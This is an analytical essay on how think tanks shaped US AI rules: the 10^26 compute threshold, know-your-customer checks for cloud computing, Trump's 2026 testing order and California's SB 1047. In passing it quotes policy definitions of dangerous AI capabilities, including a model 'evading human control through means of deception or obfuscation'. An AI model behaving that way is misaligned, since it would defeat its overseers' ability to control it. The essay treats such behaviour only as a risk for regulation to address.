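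Testing regained support in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm about cyber attacks. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change "a 180 for the Trump administration" in Fortune (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq.

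This only partly resembles the mandatory system Trump had abolished, although PPC Land, a trade news site, wrote that it closely mirrored that system. Biden required companies to send in reports but not their models, whereas Trump's order lets companies choose whether to give the government their models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities instead of a compute threshold. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Mondaq's analysis suggests that companies may still find it hard to refuse, because doing so could damage their reputations and invite national security scrutiny.

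Trump's order is closer than Biden's to Alstott's third recommendation in that it lets officials examine a model before its release. But it covers only cyber risks and gives officials no power to hold the model back.

### The three questions

Biden would almost certainly have issued an executive order on AI without RAND. He had wanted one since at least July 2023, his senior staff were working on it, and the companies had already accepted many of the ideas behind its safety provisions. The order would probably still have included some requirement to report safety tests, since that was the obvious way to follow up the companies' promises.

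RAND had more influence on what section 4 contained. If Politico's account of the drafts is right, the section would have been different without RAND, most likely in its technical details. RAND's influence is most plausible in the requirement to report large computing clusters and perhaps in the rules on DNA synthesis, which the companies' commitments don't explain. Even there, Buchanan and his colleagues might have written something similar on their own. RAND did not get independent assessments or a power to stop dangerous releases, and the public record doesn't show whether it asked the White House for either.

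RAND probably had little effect on when the order was issued. Biden was pressing his staff to hurry, and Harris was due at Sunak's summit two days after the signing. Ready-made drafts may have saved officials some weeks of work, but without them, officials would probably have made section 4 less detailed rather than delay the order.

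## Compute thresholds from research papers into law

Biden's 2023 executive order applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and laws in California and New York later used the same figure. Researchers outside government had discussed a compute threshold before the order and defended it afterwards. Giving them full credit for it combines three separate claims: that they supplied the idea, that they supplied the number, and that they justified a number the government had already chosen.

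### What 10^26 operations means

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words it learns from). Each token takes about six operations per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, help predict the next token, and the other four help work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26.

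People often mistake this total for a speed. A September 2024 ABC News story, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A computer that fast would need about 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips.

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so an H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second with 16-bit numbers, about 40% of its theoretical peak. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days, or 69 million chip-hours, to reach 10^26 operations. The minimum of 116 days for Alstott's cluster assumed that every chip always ran at full speed. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, makes similar estimates with different assumptions.

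| Chip and number format | Useful operations a second | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $139 million |
| H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 8 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $69 million |
| A100, 16-bit (Clark) | 1.9 × 10^14 | $0.80 | $119 million |

Clark added 50% to the H100 figure to account for bugs and failed runs, bringing it to $104 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth as much.

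### Where the number came from

In July 2023, three months before the order, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It called for governments to set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to report what they were building, and perhaps license the most advanced models. An appendix discussed how a law could define frontier models. One option was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", but Anderljung and colleagues stressed that they had no "definite recommendation".

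The current text of the paper is a revision dated 7 November 2023, eight days after Biden signed the order. If the July version already included the 10^26 figure, the paper is the best candidate for the first public use of that figure as a possible legal threshold. If the figure first appeared in the November revision, it may have come from the order. The next candidate is Alstott's Senate testimony, which is firmly dated to 19 September.

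Neither Alstott nor the paper showed how 10^26 was derived, and the White House's reasons for choosing it are undocumented. The most likely explanation is that it was the obvious round number for anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models and leave out existing ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and 10^26 is the next power of ten. Some proposals used 10^27, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, but officials could easily have arrived at 10^26 without help.

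There is better evidence that the paper influenced the order's definition of a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues listed four examples of dangerous capabilities, which were helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, disinformation, powerful cyber attacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order omits disinformation but gives three similar examples, which are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyber attacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

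The last phrase is so unusual that two groups of writers are unlikely to have chosen it independently. The date of the revision matters here too, but the list is part of the paper's central definition, and there would have been little reason to rewrite that in the week after the order. Unless both texts borrowed from an older one, someone drafting the order had probably read the paper, and would probably have seen the figure in the appendix too, if it was there. This makes it somewhat more likely that the number came from the paper, but doesn't prove it.

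### From the order to other laws

| Rule | Compute threshold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 1047, August 2024 | 10^26 | The governor vetoed it |
| AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule on chip exports, January 2025 | 10^26 | The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 |
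| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Signed into law |

Later drafters of American rules could have copied the 10^26 threshold from the executive order, so its repeated use doesn't necessarily reflect wide agreement among experts. A figure that the federal government already used was easier to defend than a new one, and companies had begun to plan around it. State legislators therefore didn't need a research paper to choose a number.

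The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than this poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks and report incidents. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can give a model below the threshold the same classification, and it can change the threshold.

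### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defence of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (May 2024). They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as did Anderljung. They wrote that the order and the AI Act mostly used thresholds "in line with our suggestions", which could mislead readers because the paper came out seven months after the order, too late to influence it. It also appeared three months after a California senator introduced SB 1047 with a compute threshold in it.

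Heim and Koessler start by arguing that more training compute generally makes a model better at predicting text, that models better at predicting text can generally do more, and that models that can do more could generally cause more harm. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these correlations is perfect.

The papers still favour compute thresholds for practical reasons. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Cloud providers can check the figure without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and start-ups.

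Heim and Koessler concluded that a compute threshold should determine which models get a closer look, but that tests of the model itself should determine what its developer must do afterwards. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users assess the risks they create. A platform's size is a reason to check for harm, even though size alone doesn't make it harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, also warned against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

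The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz raised a popular complaint about compute thresholds when he asked what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to "cure cancer". Under Biden's order, a company could have trained that model and sent the government a report.

Sara Hooker's objection is harder to answer. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI company, and was one of 24 people listed as authors on the 2023 white paper, which said that they did not necessarily agree with all of it. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that nobody can say with confidence how much risk comes with a given amount of compute, and that the relationship keeps changing. In her view, governments also overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A fixed threshold would therefore soon stop catching the right models.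 Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay, recommended thresholds that change over time, along with other measures and clearer rules for counting operations.

In an August 2024 revision, Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They had also recommended updating thresholds and combining them with other measures, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. But the filter argument only addresses harmless models that cross the threshold. Later tests can clear such a model after its developer has lost some time and money, but a dangerous model that stays below the threshold may never be tested.

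Defenders of compute thresholds thought such misses unlikely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* pointed out that the most advanced language models had consistently used the most training compute, so new dangers should appear in those models first. That argument was reasonable when GPT-4 was the leading model, but the pattern has since weakened. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

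Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* added that thresholds encourage companies to use less compute to avoid scrutiny. This effect is probably small, since the cost of a large training run already gives them a strong reason to economise.

### How many models are above the line

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) forecast that 81 models would pass 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 45 to 148, and that 165 would pass the EU's threshold. A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the count grows at a steady rate, Epoch's projection implies about 120 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range.

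As of late 2026, nobody outside the companies knows how many models have passed 10^26, because most developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25, from 12 developers, by about mid-2025. This count supports Clark's prediction that the EU would have to regulate far more models than it expected, since Heim and Koessler had known of only a handful a year earlier.

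Only two of the 33 models had training compute estimates above 10^26. Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, was clearly over the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI called that figure speculative and gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may have been under. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

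AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes training done after the main run. A commenter there pointed out that, because McCandlish said "most", Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Another forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Mythos 5.

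McCandlish's statement is good evidence for Hooker's argument. It also suggests that outsiders' estimates for Claude models have been too high, so fewer models may have exceeded 10^26 operations than forecasters expected.

McCandlish said the rules had already missed one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because they relied on 10^26 alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. Since the lower threshold would likely cover more of Anthropic's own models, the recommendation is more credible than a request for an exemption would be.

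### Why the measure is getting worse

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace had held from October 2023 to December 2026, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 5 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds need not fall this fast, because society may also get better at defending itself against a given level of ability.

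Training-compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses to reason at run time. A model can solve harder problems by writing out many intermediate steps, or by producing many answers and picking the best. Each token it writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning about one question uses about 2 × 10^17 operations. That is one part in 500 million of the 10^26 threshold, but it can greatly improve the answer. Heim and Koessler had expected improvements made after the main training run to be gradual, and thought them unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Within weeks of their August revision, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch could no longer estimate such models' training compute from their test scores, because part of the performance came from run-time computation.

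Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose the student has 100 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. Its own training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds, even if it is nearly as capable as the teacher.

Whether a student model crosses the EU's threshold can depend on which compute is counted. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main training run, while the EU also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. If a trillion-parameter teacher model wrote all 10 trillion training tokens, generating them would take 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to put the student over the threshold. With less artificial text, the student could stay under it. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, points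 out that the Commission could then classify the student by its abilities instead.

### Why later laws also look at money

Compute also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $50 million in 2026. A fixed threshold therefore covers more small developers over time, and they may not be able to afford lawyers and safety teams. California's legislators responded by adding a training-cost test to SB 1047 and a developer-revenue test to SB 53.

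A revenue test exempts small companies from the law, but it doesn't help the law cover powerful models trained with little compute. It does make a lower compute threshold easier to accept, because legislators can set it at 10^25 without burdening every start-up that crosses it. Anthropic's proposal, which applies to large developers, takes this approach.

### The three questions

Biden's order would probably have had a compute threshold even without the 2023 white paper, because officials needed some way to decide which companies had to report, and Buchanan had been writing about the importance of computing power since his time at CSET. But that work was also think tank research. Without any such research, the order might have relied on a description of dangerous abilities, or applied only to the companies that had already made voluntary promises. Researchers therefore deserve much of the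 credit for the idea.

The papers deserve less credit for the number. Officials who wanted a round figure just above GPT-4's training compute would probably have chosen 10^26 anyway, and the number later spread more because of the order than because of any paper. The white paper's clearest effect was probably on how the order described dangerous models. Heim and Koessler may have helped legislators defend thresholds after 2024, but they were justifying a number that others had already chosen.

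The research probably did not affect the timing of any of these rules. Biden's staff were already in a hurry, and a ready-made definition would have saved them days or weeks at most. The state laws followed legislative calendars.

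## Customer checks for cloud computing and the 2024 Commerce proposal

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training large AI models. Several think tanks had called for customer checks the year before, but the proposal is weak evidence of their influence, because in January 2021 Donald Trump had ordered Commerce to write most of it, to catch hackers.

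### The gap in the chip controls

The October 2022 controls stopped Chinese companies from importing the best AI chips but let them rent the same chips abroad. A cloud company keeps the hardware in its own data centre and sells time on it over the internet. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from May 2023, explained why the controls did not apply to these rentals. The controls covered goods, software and technology, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs them, classed cloud computing as a service.

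Chinese companies later made heavy use of the gap. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, legally used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, also legally, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 more.

CSET's paper was the first in a series linked to joint research with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. It argued that the bureau could regulate cloud services only through its power over "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. It advised against using this power to cut off every customer in China. No other country has an equivalent power, so a foreign cloud company could avoid such a ban by keeping Americans off its China sales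 team, while American companies would bear most of the cost.

Enforcement would also have been weak. Cloud companies didn't have to find out who or where their customers were, so the bureau could punish a company only by showing afterwards that it had knowingly served a forbidden customer. The second part of the series, published in June, looked at restricting only China's military, security and intelligence services. CSET thought this more practical, but warned that it too would probably fail without a know-your-customer rule.

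### Egan and Heim's scheme

In October 2023, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of GovAI worked out such a rule in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They modelled the scheme on banks' checks against money laundering.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the scheme's compute threshold at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which would have caught only a handful of customers. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into a number of operations without looking at the customer's code or data. They would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, or about 7 million and 12 million hours on an H100 for a GPT-4-sized threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing an identity check would lose access.

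To check a customer, the cloud company would collect proof of incorporation and the names of the directors and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. It would compare these with government registers and ask what the computing was for. It would then watch for broad changes in use, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it only wanted to run a finished model.

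The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and cloud companies would have to report any customer who matched one. Warning signs could include close ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing than the leading models need. Companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, would need a licence to rent computing above the threshold.

A new AI unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could fine cloud companies or make them cut off a customer. Egan and Heim wanted real penalties because few banks had obeyed the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

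When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers evaded the rule by splitting their money into smaller amounts. An AI developer could likewise evade the checks by dividing a project among several cloud companies. Those companies would have to compare records to notice, and American competition law might not allow that.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, which a bill in the House of Representatives had proposed that July. The United States can't recall a chip once it has reached China, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. A ban could also push Chinese companies towards other suppliers. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* likewise advised Commerce not to restrict American cloud services to Chinese companies. CSET thought the October 2023 update of the chip controls had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese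 cloud companies' own data centres abroad.

### An order from 2021

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets, so the order required Commerce to propose know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Commerce asked the public in September 2021 how to design these rules. It issued a proposal 28 months later.

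The claim that think tanks gave Commerce the idea of checking cloud customers fails a hoop test, because the 2021 order came more than two years before their 2023 papers. Egan and Heim never made that claim. They cited the order as a possible legal basis for their scheme. They suggested light checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold, and said Microsoft had already proposed customer checks for AI.

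President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added the requirement to report on AI training and gave Commerce until 28 January 2024 to propose a rule. The deadline fell on a Sunday, and Commerce published the proposal the next day.

### What Commerce proposed

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text of the proposal under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The rule would require every American cloud company to have a written programme for identifying its customers. Before opening an account, the company would have to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If any were foreign, it would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and the internet addresses from which they used the account. It would have to keep these records for two years after the account closed.

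Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to run the same checks, and their American suppliers would have to drop any reseller that didn't fix problems. Companies with good programmes for preventing abuse could get an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the duty to report AI training.

Commerce could also impose "special measures" requiring cloud companies to restrict a foreign person's or country's access if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the person or country was using American cloud services for cyber attacks.

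| | Egan and Heim's paper, October 2023 | Commerce proposal, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | Any customer above a compute threshold, American or foreign | Every foreign customer, however small |
| What triggers a report | A match with a "high-risk" profile | A foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyber attacks |
| Who enforces it | A new AI unit in Commerce | Commerce, through its existing programme for technology supply chains |
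| Who can be cut off | Companies on the Entity List, above the threshold | Foreign people or countries behind cyber attacks |

The two schemes would have covered very different customers. A Canadian renting a small web server would have had to prove her identity under the Commerce proposal but not under Egan and Heim's scheme. An American start-up training a model the size of GPT-4 would have been checked only under Egan and Heim's scheme.

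The two documents do match almost word for word in one passage, which defines a beneficial owner as someone who exercises "substantial control" or owns at least 25% of a business. But Egan and Heim took their definition from a US Treasury rule against money laundering, and Commerce could easily have done the same, so the match is not good evidence of copying.

### What the research could have added

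The AI training report is the part of the proposal most likely to have come from research, since the 2021 order was about hackers. It entered the proposal through Biden's order, which he signed in the same month that Egan and Heim published their paper. Unless officials saw an early draft, the paper probably came too late to influence the order. RAND is a more likely source. In September, Jeff Alstott of RAND had recommended checks on customers running very large computations, and RAND reportedly supplied drafts for that part of the order.

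A later request gives a clearer test of Egan and Heim's influence. In December 2023, Heim and Egan told Commerce in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that Biden's order would "form the basis of a KYC scheme", and supported its initial trigger of 10^26 operations. They asked Commerce to clarify that the reports also covered models whose dangers were unrelated to cyber attacks. They also wanted twice-yearly figures on how much computing each region was renting, to reveal customers staying just below the threshold.

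Six weeks later, Commerce proposed requiring reports only on models that could help with cyber attacks, and left the technical conditions that would trigger a report to later rules. It didn't ask for the regional figures. The most likely reason for the narrow scope is that this part of Biden's order rested on emergency powers over foreign cyber attacks.

### Objections to the proposal

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of hosting and cloud companies, told Commerce that its definition of a cloud service lacked "a coherent and rational scope". It also complained that Commerce hadn't explained clearly enough what an adequate identification programme would contain and had ignored "market realities" about which companies have access to customer information. The association wanted Commerce to promote the industry's own programmes against abuse before imposing any rule.

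The complaint about scope is fair if the aim is to oversee AI. The definition covered storage, networks and free trials, most of which have nothing to do with training large models. Such a broad definition makes more sense as a measure against hackers, who may need only one cheap server.

That breadth would also have reduced customers' privacy. Small foreign customers would have had to give their home addresses and a record of when and from where they logged in. Americans would have had to give enough information to show that they were American. A high compute threshold avoids most of this, because few individuals train frontier models. Egan and Heim had warned that rules that greatly affected privacy would provoke a backlash from the industry, and noted that some cloud companies sell services designed so that the companies themselves can't see a customer's data.

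### From customer checks to a licence rule

Commerce accepted comments until 29 April 2024 but did not finish the rule that year. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. He left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with the identity checks. AGORA's copy of the text, dated March 2025, is listed as proposed but not enacted, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule since.

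Congress has tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would count remote use of a chip as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security could then require licences for remote use even when the chip is in the United States. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. According to Tan, the House had passed a revised version by May 2026.

A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed on 26 June. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reported that the act would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026.

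Tan suggests Washington may have had reasons to leave the gap open. American intelligence agencies can learn about Chinese developers who use American cloud companies, and the threat of cutting off access is useful in negotiations only until the government carries it out. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

The administration then acted without Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence.

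The rule avoids the legal problem CSET had described because it controls the chip, not the service. It can therefore apply to a French company's data centre in Indonesia even if no American is involved in the sale. It also makes data centres investigate who owns their customers, so export controls now require a form of customer check.

The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At realistic speeds, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would reach three times the threshold even if they were no faster than H100s.

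The new rule is much closer to the broad restriction that CSET and Egan and Heim had advised against than to the targeted schemes they proposed, although officials will consider licences case by case. It also still lets Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States, a practice the 2024 proposal would at least have made visible. Tan had warned that closing only the overseas route would encourage this.

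Think tanks are unlikely to have determined when the rule was released. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that it came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Officials can hardly have written such a complicated rule in a week, so the scandal more likely hastened its release than inspired it. The bureau says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control and makes its origins harder to trace.

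### The three questions

Commerce would almost certainly have proposed identity checks for cloud customers even without any think tank research on AI. Trump had ordered them in 2021, and Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy promised to carry out that order.

The research probably affected the proposal's content by helping to add the AI training report. Several groups and Microsoft were recommending something similar by the autumn of 2023, so the proposal would probably have been much the same if any one of them, including Egan and Heim, had not done so. The proposal did not include the features that set Egan and Heim's scheme apart, such as checks on large American customers and reports based on risk profiles.

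Researchers may have affected the timing of the proposal more than they seem to have intended. Commerce had worked on the 2021 order for three years without proposing a rule, then proposed one within three months of Biden's AI order. If RAND or others persuaded the White House to include cloud computing in that order, they may have brought the proposed identity checks forward by months. Commerce never finished the rule, so the earlier date has had no practical effect.

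## California's SB 1047 and the Center for AI Safety

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Critics often said that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research group, had drafted the bill. CAIS had organised the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and its lobbying arm was one of the bill's three official sponsors.

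### What a sponsor does

In Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the legislator who introduces it. California calls that legislator the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside organisation that proposes a bill, helps to draft it and campaigns for it. Committee reports name the sponsors, so their involvement is public, but being named as a sponsor doesn't show how much of the text an organisation wrote.

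Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco best known for his housing laws, authored SB 1047. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth movement Encode Justice, and Economic Security California, a progressive group that wanted more competition in the AI market. CAIS had set up the Action Fund partly because its own charitable status restricts lobbying.

### What the bill required

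The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a February 2024 press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, that training such a model would cost over $100 million. By June, Wiener had made that cost a separate condition, so the bill covered only models that met both.

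Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol describing how the developer would test for dangers. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes the AI committed on its own. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and let employees take concerns to the state's attorney general.

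The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. In the spring version of the bill, the penalty was up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024).

Cloud companies would have to check the identity of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model. This rule was closer to Egan and Heim's scheme than to the Commerce Department's proposal of the previous month, because it applied to Americans as well as foreigners and only to very large customers. The bill would also create a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' reports, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute for researchers, start-ups and community groups. CalCompute was a state version of the national resource that Stanford had campaigned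 for.

### Who wrote it

Wiener says he became interested in AI safety at dinners and salons where people from AI labs and start-ups told him about the risks. In September 2023 he published an "intent bill", an outline that tells the public what a legislator is planning. He recalled on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that the outline was "largely consistent" with SB 1047. He texted the outline to investors and technology executives and got almost no response.

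Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, gave a similar account on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* in May 2024. He said Wiener published the outline first and then asked the three sponsors to help develop it. They gave technical advice and suggested wording, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions.

The opposing account comes mainly from Pirate Wires, a technology news site. In July 2024 Brandon Gorrell wrote there that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Ball made the same claim about CAIS and Hendrycks in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* and referred readers to Gorrell's article, so the two accounts are not independent. Gorrell's evidence was Calvin's interview, Hendrycks's detailed thread explaining the bill soon after its introduction, and his testimony to a legislative committee. But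 Calvin had said that Wiener's office decided what went into the bill, and people can explain a bill in detail without having written it.

Calvin's answer doesn't settle the matter either, since a senator can make every final decision about a text that someone else drafted. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, wrote that the bill "owes much of its specifics" to the sponsors. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. He was defending the bill's scientific basis, but he is unlikely to have described a text written by his own staff that way.

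The sponsors therefore probably wrote much of the technical language of a bill Wiener had already outlined. There is no direct evidence that Hendrycks personally drafted it. It is also unclear whether CAIS gave Wiener the idea, though people with similar views spoke to him early on. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says his ex-girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator, apparently Wiener, some months before the senator decided to act.

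Some of the bill's wording came from Biden's executive order. The bill defined a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second", with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. The order has the same two figures and the same unusual phrase, "transitively connected". Two groups would not arrive at all three by chance, so the bill's drafters must have copied the order, though they left out its condition that the machines be in a single data centre. RAND may have helped to write the order's rules on clusters. If it did, a think tank with no known role in SB 1047 supplied some of the bill's wording.

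CalCompute came from Economic Security California, according to Astral Codex Ten. The group, a sponsor of the bill, also defended a rule requiring cloud companies and developers to publish uniform prices, hoping this would help small firms compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To show why academics needed CalCompute, the Senate committee's analysis quoted a newspaper article in which Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, later one of the bill's most prominent opponents, warned that the public sector was falling behind industry.

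Legislative committees also wrote parts of the bill. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee worked out the definition of artificial intelligence with Wiener and others. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made much larger changes. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) includes most of the bill's text with the changes marked, so it is better evidence of who wrote what than any of the interviews.

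### Who obtained the amendments

| Change | When | Who obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need not be able to shut down copies outside their control | By June 2024 | Open-source developers |
| Models judged harmless in advance lose their exemption | June | Assembly privacy committee |
| Independent audits become compulsory from 2028 | June | Assembly privacy committee |
| The Frontier Model Division disappears | August | Anthropic |
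| Fines apply only after harm or an imminent threat | August | Anthropic, among others |
| Uniform price lists disappear | August | Start-ups and larger companies |
| CalCompute moves to the University of California | August | Assembly privacy committee |

An early version of SB 1047 exempted developers from most duties if they could show before training that their model would not be dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could test a model that didn't exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every covered model had to meet the full requirements, a result that business lobbyists may have regretted.

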